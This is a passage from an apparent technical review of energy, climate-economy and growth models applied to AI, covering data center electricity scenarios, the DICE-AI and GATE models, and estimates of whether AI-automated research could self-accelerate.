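For example, suppose income per person grows 1 percent a year in one pathway and 2.5 percent in another. After 25 years, people in the richer world earn 1.45 times as much. If the income elasticity is 2.5, the central value in the KAIST study, they buy 2.5 times as much computing. If incomes are instead the same but efficiency improves by 6 percent a year in one scenario and 34 percent in the other, roughly the slow and rapid rates in that study, the energy needed per operation differs by a factor of ten after only ten years.

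The history of data centers also fits the finding. Growth in their electricity use rose from less than 1 percent a year in the 2010s to 17 percent in 2025. Growth in world population and income changed far less over those years, apart from the pandemic. A model using only the SSP variables could hardly have produced such a change.

The SSPs have the wrong axes for mapping AI's electricity use. They separate worlds by how hard it is to cut emissions and adapt to climate change, while data center demand depends mostly on how fast AI spreads and how fast chips and software improve. A modeler who runs all five SSPs with one data center path each will leave out most of the uncertainty, even though the results will look thorough. Readers may also attribute differences in the results to the storylines when those differences come from the attached technology assumptions.

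As in any ensemble, the size of each kind of uncertainty depends on the ranges the researchers chose. If the five pathways differed more in their levels of digital transformation, the gap between them would grow. But only a large change would reverse the result, because efficiency and demand growth compound every year and the historical record supports wide ranges for both.

The choice of periods is a more serious limitation. Data centers' electricity use has not gone through a long decline since 2010, so modelers have no example from those years of efficiency clearly outpacing demand. They would need assumptions from elsewhere to build a scenario of lasting decline.

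Fan and colleagues recommend that energy statistics and models treat data centers as a separate sector. Modelers could then vary demand and efficiency directly and combine each pair of values with each SSP. The SSPs would still be useful because they determine how much electricity everyone else uses and how clean the electricity supply is. Fan and colleagues calculate that, from 2030, the electricity data centers use must emit less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour to be compatible with limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Meeting that limit depends more on the rest of the energy system than on AI.

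### Combining and extending the sets

Fixed sets are easy to combine. In *Moving bits instead of watts* (October 2026), Qu, Shi and colleagues paired the IEA's four cases with nine climate policy paths to get 36 scenarios. For each, they checked whether power grids could connect all the data centers that companies would want by 2030. If countries rely on expanding their energy systems locally, 10 to 15 percent of the world's data center capacity would still be waiting for a connection that year. If companies instead build where power is available and send computing work there over fiber-optic cables, more than 95 percent of the delayed capacity could start operating.

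Qu and colleagues ran every IEA case under every climate policy path, so they could also see whether the case or the policy matters more. The amount of delayed capacity was highly sensitive to climate policy, because stricter policy brings more wind and solar power, which needs more transmission lines.

Borrowed scenarios can also be out of date. In three of the nine policy paths, strict climate action begins around 2020, which did not happen. These paths account for 12 of the 36 scenarios, although the study was published in 2026 and its results are for 2030.

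*Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos, June 2026) extends the IEA's set of cases in a study of Europe. It uses three forecasts, from the IEA, the market analysis firm ICIS and the consultancy McKinsey, with seven variants of each. Four variants follow the IEA's cases. In the other three, growth breaks down at different times and the data center fleet temporarily shrinks. The 21 scenarios add between 73 and 723 TWh to Europe's electricity demand in 2050. In 17 of them, power station emissions are higher than in the scenario without AI at some point between 2030 and 2045, because gas, coal and oil plants cover the shortfall in electricity.

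As with the GCAM ensembles, the share of 17 in 21 is not a probability. The figures for 2050 also depend on how growth slows after the published forecasts end. For the IEA's base forecast, Hemmati and colleagues assume growth of 11 percent a year until 2030, 10 percent until 2035, 5 percent until 2040 and 2.5 percent after that. If growth stayed at 5 percent during the 2040s, the total in 2050 would be 27 percent higher.

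The variants can't be compared directly with the IEA's current cases of the same names, because the growth rates have changed. Hemmati and colleagues use growth in data center capacity of about 21 percent a year for Lift-Off, 6 percent for High Efficiency and 3 percent for Headwinds. In the IEA's revised tables, world capacity grows 16 percent a year from 2024 to 2030 in Lift-Off and 13 percent in the other two cases. Both versions appeared within the same year, so a result cited by case name is ambiguous without the edition.

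### En-ROADS and the disputed starting value

Climate Interactive's *New in En‑ROADS* (2026) announced a data center module in July for En-ROADS, a climate simulator that the organization develops with the business school MIT Sloan. Users move sliders and see at once how electricity use, emissions and temperature respond. The module multiplies four quantities:

electricity = population × GDP per person × computing per dollar of GDP × energy per unit of computing

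This is the identity E = S × γ with S split into three parts. In the standard scenario, data centers use about 810 TWh in 2026 and nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100.

The starting value of 810 TWh is surprisingly high. Climate Interactive's guide to the module also cites the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 but doesn't reconcile the two. One year of growth can't explain the gap, since Gartner's estimate for 2026 is 565 TWh. A different estimate of the world's total electricity use can't explain it either, because the guide equates 810 TWh with 2.5 percent of that total and 485 TWh with 1.5 percent, and both imply a total of about 32,000 TWh. The gap must therefore come from the estimates of data center use, perhaps because they count different buildings and equipment.

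Estimates of how much electricity data centers use today differ by 245 TWh (810 versus 565 TWh), which is more than the 175 TWh between the highest and lowest IEA cases for 2030. En-ROADS starts in 2026 at nearly the level that the Headwinds Case reaches in 2030.

A wrong starting value carries through to the end of a forecast, as it did in the 1999 forecast, but it doesn't by itself move the boundary on a regime map. The dispute would still affect the map if it came from counting different kinds of equipment, because AI servers and ordinary office servers are growing at very different rates.

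En-ROADS also has an advantage over a fixed set, which is that users can look for the boundary between regimes themselves. Efficiency in the module comes from experience. Climate Interactive explains in its answers to common questions that a "progress ratio" of 0.8 means that new equipment needs 20 percent less energy per unit of computing each time capacity doubles. Some arithmetic gives the boundary. If computing doubles and energy per unit falls to 0.8 of its old value, electricity use multiplies by

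2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

Energy use would stay level only if the ratio were 0.5. In recent data on AI hardware, computing grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency improves 1.34 times, so energy per operation falls by about 20 percent with each doubling of computing. That gives a ratio of about 0.8, the same as in the example.

This boundary holds only while computing grows at a steady percentage rate. If growth stopped, companies would keep replacing old servers and gaining experience, so efficiency would continue to improve and electricity use could fall even at a ratio of 0.8. The module therefore supports the simpler models' conclusion that AI's electricity use is most likely to start falling when computing growth slows.

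The sliders also cover a possible increase in economic growth from AI, which the standard scenario sets to zero because estimates differ widely. Setting it to zero could matter more than any assumption about data centers. Spencer and Singh estimate separately that faster economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent. One percent of the energy that the world's consumers use is about 1,200 TWh, roughly as much as all data centers use in 2035 in the Base Case.

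### What a few named cases can and cannot do

A small set of scenarios allows the use of very detailed models. Qu and colleagues simulated the hourly operation of power systems more than 11 million times to cover their 36 scenarios, which they could not have done for thousands of demand paths. Naming the scenarios also helps, because a minister can remember four cases and ask two agencies to plan for the same one. The IEA assigns no probabilities to its cases, but everyone who uses the same edition is discussing the same numbers.

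In a fixed scenario set, the boundaries between regimes can fall between cases. In the European study, emissions rise above the path without AI in 17 of 21 scenarios, and the other four mostly have slow growth. A government would want to know the growth rate at which the extra emissions begin. Hemmati and colleagues could estimate it with a few more runs of the same model, choosing one forecast and raising its growth rate in small steps.

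The IEA's set has a more important gap, since no case combines the weak demand of the Headwinds Case with the large savings of the High Efficiency Case. Applying the High Efficiency Case's percentage savings to the Headwinds Case gives a rough estimate of electricity use of 765 TWh in 2030 and 800 TWh in 2035, an increase of less than 1 percent a year. Slightly weaker demand or slightly faster efficiency gains would make electricity use fall. The savings might be smaller if companies invest less in new equipment, so the boundary between rising and falling use could be further away. A fifth case with weak demand and high efficiency would test this, and it would be more useful if the IEA also published how much computing each case involves.

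## AI inside a climate-economy model: the DICE-AI study

GCAM, the IEA's cases and the SSPs all take economic growth as given, so none of them can show what happens to emissions if AI makes the whole economy grow faster. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) included this effect by adding an AI industry to DICE, William Nordhaus's small cost-benefit model. They find that AI raises greenhouse gas emissions unless climate policy becomes stricter, and that the increase depends heavily on how much economic growth AI brings.

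### How AI enters the model

The study builds on DICE-2023, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) present in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*. In DICE, an imaginary planner who knows all the equations decides how much the world consumes, invests and spends on cutting emissions in each five-year period.

In the extended model, DICE-AI, the planner can also invest in AI capital, such as data centers. AI capital and a small share of the workforce produce AI output, which speeds up productivity growth:

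growth of *A* = growth in DICE + θ × (extra AI output) × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

*A* is productivity, and θ sets the strength of the effect. The last factor means that the same AI output adds less growth as productivity rises, because new ideas become harder to find. AI output also automates tasks, which raises capital owners' share of income from 30 percent toward 34 or 40 percent.

Emissions, before any cuts that the planner pays for, are

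E = (1 − Ω) × (σ<sub>K</sub> K + σ<sub>AI</sub> K<sub>AI</sub>)

K is ordinary capital and K<sub>AI</sub> is AI capital. Each σ is the carbon dioxide that a dollar of the corresponding capital causes per year, and it is higher for AI. Ω is the share of emissions that people avoid by using AI, for example to run power grids better. In the model, these reductions cost nothing but can't exceed 10 percent.

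Finally, AI capital reduces the damage from warming, for example through better flood warnings. Warming of 3 °C destroys 3.12 percent of output without AI, but would destroy 1.81 percent with unlimited AI capital.

### Two prospects for growth

Estimates of AI's economic effect differ so widely that Ye and colleagues modeled two prospects. In the first, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information and communications technology (ICT) did. Output per person grows about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century, while in DICE without AI that growth slows to 1.8 percent by 2100. In the second, AI starts a new industrial revolution (IR), and growth reaches 4.1 percent a year by 2100.

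The IR-like prospect is based on historical analogy. Ye and colleagues estimate that three earlier industrial revolutions multiplied growth by 2.5, 2.24 and 2.08, and they chose parameters that multiply it by about 2.3. The third is the digital revolution after 1970, so information technology is the precedent for both prospects, even though its influence is modest in one and doubles growth in the other.

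The planner invests whatever maximizes welfare and faces no delays, so neither prospect predicts what companies will do. In the IR-like prospect with an optimal carbon tax, the world spends $0.04 trillion on cutting emissions in 2025, which is 0.2% of what it invests in AI. That implies about $20 trillion of AI investment that year, or between $14 trillion and $30 trillion allowing for rounding. Even $14 trillion is about a tenth of world output and far above the study's own 2020 estimate of $0.42 trillion, so the IR-like run was already unrealistic in its first years.

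### Emissions in 2100

The main runs assume that climate policy stays weak. The average carbon price starts at $6 per ton in 2020 and rises 2.5 percent a year, reaching about $43 in 2100. The table splits emissions in 2100 by cause, in billions of tons of carbon dioxide (Gt). The savings are the difference between the study's total and its other figures.

| | ICT-like | IR-like |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
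| Added by wider economic growth | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved by uses of AI | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |

AI adds 0.1 °C to warming by 2100 in the ICT-like prospect and 0.8 °C in the IR-like one. In the ICT-like prospect, more than half of the added emissions come from factories, vehicles and other ordinary capital in a larger economy, so a study that covers only data centers omits those emissions.

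The savings equal 9.8 and 10.0 percent of emissions before savings, so both prospects are at or near the 10 percent ceiling. That ceiling is questionable for the IR-like prospect, where AI speeds up innovation across the economy but saves about the same share of emissions as the modest AI of the other prospect. The price of replacing fossil fuels also follows a fixed path, though an AI that more than doubles economic growth would presumably speed up work on batteries and solar cells.

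### The break-even cut

Ye and colleagues also asked how large the savings would have to be for AI to leave emissions unchanged. Let B be emissions without AI, G the amount that wider growth adds and C the amount that computing adds. AI makes no difference to emissions when

(1 − Ω) × (B + G + C) = B

so the break-even saving is

Ω = 1 − B / (B + G + C).

This share is a regime boundary. AI raises emissions if its uses save a smaller share and lowers them if they save a larger one. The comparison is with a world without AI in the same year, whereas the demand-dominant and efficiency-dominant regimes compare one year's electricity use with the next. AI could therefore raise emissions even while its own electricity use is falling.

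For the ICT-like prospect, the formula gives 1 − 61.8/84.5, or 27 percent, close to the 28 percent that Ye and colleagues report. For the IR-like prospect, it gives 1 − 61.8/123.4, or 50 percent, but they report about 90 percent. A 90 percent cut would be needed only if emissions before savings were 618 Gt. Ye and colleagues do not explain the difference, so 50 percent is the safer figure for 2100.

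Ye and colleagues illustrate how hard such cuts would be by comparing them with differences between countries. The world's carbon intensity in 2050 would have to fall from Cambodia's present level to that of Greece in the ICT-like prospect, and from Pakistan's to Sweden's in the IR-like prospect.

### Are the computing emissions plausible?

Computing emissions of 9.9 and 40.4 Gt look very high next to projections of data center electricity. Fan and colleagues' highest projection, 5,000 TWh, would cause 2.5 Gt of emissions at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. However, that projection is for 2050 and covers only electricity. Ye and colleagues also include embodied emissions, those from making the equipment and buildings, and attribute about two-thirds of the energy to making them. If emissions divide the same way, the 2.5 Gt upper bound for 2050 triples to 7.5 Gt.

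DICE-AI stays below that bound in 2050. Under weak climate policy, AI capital grows from $0.95 trillion in 2020 to $51.5 trillion in 2050. At the starting rate of 0.23 kilograms per dollar, that capital would emit 11.9 Gt. But Ye and colleagues assume that AI's emissions per dollar at first fall 3.4 times as fast as those of ordinary capital, and that the two rates of decline converge by 2050. If emissions per dollar of ordinary capital fall 1.5 percent a year, as emissions per dollar of output initially do in DICE-2023, AI capital emits about 4 Gt in 2050.

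The starting rate is also reasonable, though partly by luck. Ye and colleagues divided the 220 million tons emitted by all data centers in 2020 by $0.95 trillion of AI capital, which gives about 0.23 kilograms per dollar. But AI accounted for only about a fifth of data center electricity even in 2025, and the capital figure comes mostly from investment in AI companies, which may not spend the money on data centers. These two mismatches seem to roughly cancel. For comparison, the Colossus supercomputer, running at full power on electricity at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, would emit 0.19 kilograms a year per dollar of hardware, before embodied emissions.

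The results for 2100 depend more on what happens after 2050, when AI's emissions per dollar fall only as fast as those of the rest of the economy. Ye and colleagues cite an IEA projection that these will fall by about 1 percent a year for the whole economy under current policies. For electricity, they cite a record fall of about 3 percent in 2024 and a projected fall of 3.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2027. If the emissions per dollar of AI capital fell by 3 percent a year after 2050 instead of 1 percent, its emissions in 2100 would be 64 percent lower, at 3.6 and 14.6 Gt.

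That improvement would have to come from cleaner electricity and factories. More efficient chips would not produce it by themselves, because the model's emissions are calculated per dollar, not per computation. In the supercomputer data of Pilz and colleagues, energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year while the cost of computing fell about 1.3-fold, so a dollar of hardware drew almost as much power as before.

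The 40.4 Gt in the IR-like prospect is harder to judge. If a third of it came from electricity at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, AI would use 27,000 TWh, not far below the world's total use today. But today's use is a poor guide to what this prospect's much larger economy would need. With an optimal carbon tax, that economy spends about $95 trillion on eliminating all emissions in 2100. Eliminating them costs 2.7 percent of output in DICE-2023, so output would be about $3,500 trillion, or 26 times the 2020 level.

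The next table shows how far the uncertainty about computing moves the regime boundary. It keeps the study's figures for wider economic growth.

| Computing emissions in 2100 | Break-even saving, ICT-like | Break-even saving, IR-like |
|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 27% | 50% |
| AI capital improves 3% a year after 2050 | 21% | 37% |
| Zero | 17% | 26% |

Every value is above the 10 percent ceiling, so AI raises emissions in the model even if data centers emit nothing. Whether AI raises emissions on balance therefore depends on the growth effect and the ceiling, while the computing estimate mainly affects the size of the increase. The ceiling deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Ye and colleagues take a range of 4 to 24 percent from the literature, although 24 percent applies only to certain sectors. If savings reached 24 percent across the economy and computing emitted nothing, AI would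 lower emissions in the ICT-like prospect.

### Two thousand runs and two prospects

To show the uncertainty in their results, Ye and colleagues ran the model 2,000 times with random values for three inputs: the ceiling on savings, the speed at which AI capital becomes cleaner, and AI's ability to reduce climate damage. They took the limits of each input from published studies and assumed a normal distribution around the central value. They did not draw the growth effect at random but treated it as two separate cases.

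Keeping the growth prospect separate is defensible, because nobody has a sound basis for saying how likely a new industrial revolution is. A single distribution over both prospects would have hidden a guess about that likelihood inside an average. But the shaded bands that summarize the runs then show only the smaller uncertainties. Moving from one prospect to the other adds 35 Gt to emissions in 2100, and Ye and colleagues call the growth prospect a deeper source of uncertainty than the inputs they varied.

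The runs were also unlikely to reach the other regime. The ceiling on savings has a mean of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points, so the ICT-like break-even of 27 percent is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. With the other inputs at their central values, fewer than one run in 2,000 would reach it.

Two growth prospects are also too few to show where AI stops lowering the optimal carbon tax and starts raising it. In the ICT-like prospect, AI reduces climate damage, so the optimal tax in 2100 is $291 per ton, compared with $356 in DICE without AI. In the IR-like prospect, the tax is higher, at $557. The switch happens somewhere between growth of 2.1 and 4.1 percent a year, and runs with intermediate growth effects would show where.

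*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes another limitation of random sampling, which is that each run is deterministic, so its planner knows the drawn values and never has to act under uncertainty. One alternative is min-max regret. Regret is the welfare lost by following a policy other than the best one for the world that turns out to be real, and the method picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

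Suppose a government must choose between weak climate policy and a 2 °C limit before it knows which prospect is real. The table uses the study's welfare results to show the regret of each choice, meaning the percentage of consumption permanently lost compared with the optimal carbon tax.

| Policy | Regret if AI is ICT-like | Regret if AI is IR-like |
|---|---|---|
| Weak climate policy | 1.31 | 22.25 |
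| 2 °C limit | 0.53 | 1.61 |

The 2 °C limit has the smaller regret in both columns, so the government can choose between these two policies without estimating the probability of either prospect. The result still depends on the model's estimate of climate damage.

### The disputed damage function

That estimate is the most criticized part of DICE. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) wrote that the damage function of an earlier version was "made up out of thin air", with no theory or data behind it. A modeler could just as reasonably let damage rise with the cube of temperature instead of the square, and would get very different losses at high temperatures. He argued that random sampling does not help because the probability distributions are as arbitrary as the function. He preferred to ask experts directly about the likelihood and cost of a catastrophe.

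Of the 3.1 percent loss at 3 °C in Barrage and Nordhaus's current function, 1.6 points come from a survey of published estimates, 1 point from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 points from their own judgment about effects the literature leaves out. They warn that the function is not well suited to warming above 4 °C. The IR-like prospect with weak policy reaches 4.2 °C in 2100 and 6.9 °C later, so its welfare losses come partly from temperatures where the function has little support.

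Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, accept that the uncertainty will persist but think it would be a mistake to abandon such models while research on damages is advancing quickly. Regulators need some value for the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, and a US court has ruled that the value is not zero. Other researchers have replaced the disputed parts of the models. Rennert and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, built new damage functions for four sectors, which raised their estimate of the harm from $59 to $80 per ton. Dietz and Stern (2015) found that strong emission cuts are optimal in DICE itself once the model includes effects on growth, steeper damages and climate risk. Their result supports Pindyck's complaint that modelers can obtain very different answers, but it also shows which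 assumptions produce them.

Ye and colleagues also tested two other damage functions. Under weak climate policy, the climate costs of ICT-like AI cancel 21 percent of its benefits with the standard function and 5 percent with a milder one. If warming instead slows economic growth year after year, they cancel 106 percent, and the world would be better off without AI. The 2,000 runs do not show this boundary between beneficial and harmful AI because they all use the same damage function.

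Climate policy makes the dispute over damage functions much less important. Under a 2 °C limit, climate costs cancel 8 to 16 percent of the benefits of ICT-like AI across all three functions. A government can adopt that limit without knowing which function is right.

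## GATE and the threshold for self-accelerating progress

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates AI's effect on economic growth, which Ye and colleagues had to choose in advance. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model because it links AI development, the automation of work and the world economy. Like DICE, it has a short list of equations and an imaginary planner who maximizes welfare. Users can change the inputs on a website and see the results at once.

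### From investment to output and back

The central quantity in GATE is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by a factor for better algorithms:

C = Q × S

Q is the computation that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task, S doubles. According to studies that Epoch AI cites, this has happened every 9 to 16 months, so S has grown 1.7 to 2.5 times a year. Effective compute then changes as follows:

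growth of C = growth of S − depreciation + (new hardware / existing hardware)

Better software improves every chip already in use, while better chip designs affect only new purchases. Chips lose about 30 percent of their capacity a year through wear and obsolescence.

The planner can buy chips or pay for research. Research improves software according to

growth of S = θ × S<sup>−φ</sup> × (research spending)<sup>λ</sup>

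where θ sets the overall productivity of research. A positive φ means that each further gain is harder to find, and a λ below 1 means that doubling the spending less than doubles the growth rate. Hardware follows an equation of the same form.

Effective compute then automates tasks. GATE ranks all human work from easy to hard, and AI can do a larger share of it as the largest training run grows. AI automates nothing until training compute reaches a first threshold, and it can do everything once training compute reaches a second. In between, every tenfold increase in training compute automates an equal share of the remaining work. The distance between the thresholds, called the FLOP gap, therefore determines how suddenly automation happens. If training compute grows tenfold a year, automation takes six years with a gap of six orders of magnitude and three years with a gap of three. Using more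 compute per task when running a model can partly replace training compute. In one of Epoch AI's examples, 100 times as much compute per task is equivalent to a training run ten times as large.

The remaining effective compute runs "digital workers", whose number equals the computation assigned to a task divided by what one human-equivalent worker needs. Output is

Y = A × W<sup>1−α−μ</sup> × K<sup>α</sup> × F<sup>μ</sup>

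where K is ordinary capital, F is land and other resources that nobody can produce, A is a constant, and α and μ set how much K and F matter. W combines the work done on all tasks:

W = (average over tasks of (humans + digital workers)<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The exponent ρ is negative, which makes tasks complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others. The table assumes ρ = −1 for illustration and shows how high W can rise, compared with a world without AI, if the supply of digital workers is unlimited but AI can't do every task.

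| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum W if displaced workers move to other tasks | Maximum W if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Once AI can do every task, human labor no longer limits growth, and the economy can add AI workers as fast as it can build computers.

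In the last equation, consumption and all forms of investment together can't exceed output, Y. Higher output therefore leaves more to spend on chips and research, which completes the feedback loop.

### Why the planner invests so much

With GATE's default settings, investment in computing can exceed 10 percent of world output. The planner in the IR-like version of DICE-AI also spent at least a tenth of world output on AI in the first years, for much the same reason. Both planners know the equations and receive all the benefits, so they give up consumption now for a large and certain reward. Epoch AI warns that this set-up may substantially overstate the path of the economy.

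Users can add or strengthen three frictions that lower the result. One is the cost of building quickly. Let *x* be the computing added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock. The total cost, as a multiple of what that stock would cost to replace, is

((1 + *ax*)<sup>χ</sup> − 1) / (χ*a*)

where *a* and χ (chi) set how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With *a* = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration, the cost per chip rises as follows:

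| Computing added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Cost per chip, relative to slow expansion |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times |

The 2.6-fold growth in world computing capacity in the year to November 2026 lies between the last two rows. Any forecast that starts from the present boom therefore depends heavily on the settings of this friction.

A second friction reduces the return the planner expects from research. Companies that pay for a discovery usually share its benefits with competitors, so they do less research than a planner would. A third friction delays investment by replacing the planner's perfect knowledge with several possible automation paths, each with a probability. The paths coincide at first, then all but one level off before full automation, and the planner rules paths out as evidence arrives.

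In that last option, the true path always ends in full automation, so the model's planner can invest too cautiously but can never build a vast number of data centers for AI that stops improving. Energy planners would want to see that second case, since it would leave power stations without customers. Users can approximate it by making full automation require an enormous amount of compute, but the model's planner will then usually know about that requirement from the start.

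### Limits on energy and hardware

GATE sets ceilings on hardware and software efficiency. The growth rate of each falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude left before its ceiling. If chips could become at most a million times more efficient, their rate of improvement would halve after a thousandfold gain.

Energy enters only as heat. Usable computing is

Q / (1 + Q / limit)

so at the limit half of it is lost. Epoch AI sets the limit at 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations a year. It assumes that computers could use 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, with chips at the theoretical maximum of today's technology, which is 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule. That amount of energy is about 14 million TWh a year, more than 400 times the world's electricity use, and the assumed chips are about 6,000 times as efficient as the Colossus supercomputer.

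This limit does not affect any forecast for the next few decades. At the efficiency of Colossus, all the world's electricity would support less than a millionth of the compute it allows. Epoch AI lists electricity supply among the constraints to add in later versions. Until then, the only way for users to imitate a slow grid is to raise the cost of fast expansion. This makes rapid growth more expensive but does not cap compute, so a planner who expands a little more slowly can still end up needing more electricity than the world's power stations can supply.

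GCAM models electricity supply in detail but takes economic growth as given, while GATE calculates growth but does not model electricity supply. A modeler could therefore run GATE to get several paths for computing, use them as inputs to GCAM, and check which ones the power system could supply, and at what price.

### What a reviewer praised and doubted

An outside reviewer for Epoch AI recommended publication and praised GATE for separating hardware gains from software gains, which the reviewer had not seen in earlier economic models. The reviewer also thought GATE gives more weight to physical limits and human bottlenecks than technology executives usually do.

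The most serious doubt concerns ρ, which stays constant while everything else changes. AI that starts by doing routine work for experienced staff may later manage or replace them, so it could go from complementing those workers to substituting for them. Since ρ determines how much the last human tasks limit output, letting it vary could change the results qualitatively, not only in size.

In GATE, a model trained with a tenth of the compute a task requires needs 10 to 100 times as much computation to perform it. The reviewer objected that the largest models usually cost more per token and asked for an explicit argument that they need fewer tokens. The reviewer also asked for the effects of taxes and subsidies, and questioned whether companies really do too little AI research, since they don't pay for the harm it may cause.

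Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE leaves out the supply of training data, which probably makes its projected automation too fast. It also acknowledges that software progress has more than one dimension, because some discoveries make existing abilities cheaper and others create new ones. GATE also assumes that productivity outside AI never improves, so AI can't speed up research in medicine or materials. Epoch AI expects this assumption to make the model's growth estimates too low.

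### When AI does the research

In GATE, AI contributes to its own progress by raising economic output, which pays for research. AI could also contribute more directly by doing AI research itself. GATE doesn't represent this explicitly, because research in the model depends on total spending, regardless of whether people or AI do the work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) asks whether this shorter loop could speed itself up without any new chips. Better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further. But the easy discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Whether the loop speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

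Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) counts software quality as having doubled when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when some other improvement is equally useful for research.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the AI workforce doubles each time software doubles. If *r* = 0.5, software doubles only when cumulative effort quadruples, so each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before and, with twice as many workers, twice as long. If *r* = 2, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much work as the one before, so twice as many workers finish it in 71 percent of the time.

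| Software doubling | AI workforce | Months if *r* = 0.5 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Third | 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 8 | 32 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Fifth | 16 | 64 | 4 | 1 |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In general, the length of each doubling is the length of the previous one multiplied by

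2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

With *r* = 2, the doubling times add up to less than 14 months however many doublings there are, so software would become infinitely good within 14 months. Because this is impossible, Davidson and Houlden let *r* fall toward zero as software approaches a ceiling.

The threshold exists only when AI does the research. As long as humans do it, the workforce grows through hiring, and software improves at roughly *r* times the growth rate of research effort, so *r* values of 0.9 and 1.1 produce similar, steady progress.

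In practice, twice as many researchers don't make progress twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same computers. Davidson and Houlden represent this with a number *p* between 0 and 1, which changes the multiplier to

2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

A low *p* makes the speed-up or slowdown more gradual but leaves the boundary at *r* = 1.

### Estimates of *r*

Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows, and found that software probably improves faster, which implies an *r* above 1. Davidson and Houlden started from a measured value for image-recognition software and adjusted it in five steps:

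| Step | *r* after this step |
|---|---|
| Measured value for the efficiency of training image-recognition software | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Software also improves after the main training, for example through better prompting | 4 |
| The computing available for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
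| Further gains become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first number is a direct measurement of *r*, and it comes from a different kind of AI from the language models that would do the research. The adjustments are large and partly offset each other. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Using 1.7 would lower the final value to about 1.0, the boundary, and using 2.5 would raise it to 1.5.

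They give *r* a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6. The chance that *r* exceeds 1 is then ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58 percent, which they round to 60. They intend this figure as a probability, unlike the shares of runs in a GCAM ensemble, but it depends entirely on the median and range they chose.

An *r* of 1.2 also produces a weaker acceleration than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. With Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions, *p* is 0.3, so the second doubling takes only 3 percent less time than the first. As *r* declines toward zero at the ceiling, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way there, when the doubling time has shortened by only about an eighth.

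Most of the speed in their median case comes from a separate assumption that progress becomes eight times as fast (range 2 to 32) when AI first takes over the research. They estimate a 60 percent chance that AI then makes more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year. A forecaster who doubts this estimate has at least as much reason to question the initial jump as to question *r*.

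### Whether scarce computing blocks the loop

AI researchers can write code and propose ideas, but they still have to test the ideas on computers. If the number of chips stays fixed, a larger workforce has to share them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more thinking can replace more experiments. Labor and computing are complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

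Davidson and Houlden assume a value of exactly 1. They also define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. The table shows how much faster research would go if computing stays fixed, labor and computing start out equally important, and nobody duplicates work.

| Increase in research labor | Elasticity 0.5 (complements) | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 (substitutes) |
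|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 900 times | 2.0 times | 30 times | 240 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research can never go more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers there are. Each increase in labor adds less than the last, so *r* falls below the threshold of 1 well before software reaches its ceiling, and the loop stops even if new ideas are plentiful.

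Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing. They fitted two versions of the same equation to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labor and computing are substitutes in the baseline version but complements in the version that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models. The choice matters because a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size, but no more than before if each experiment has to be ten times as large.

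The two results come from the same data but lie on opposite sides of the boundary. More data of this kind may not settle the question, because companies have expanded labor and computing together and have never increased labor 900-fold on fixed hardware.

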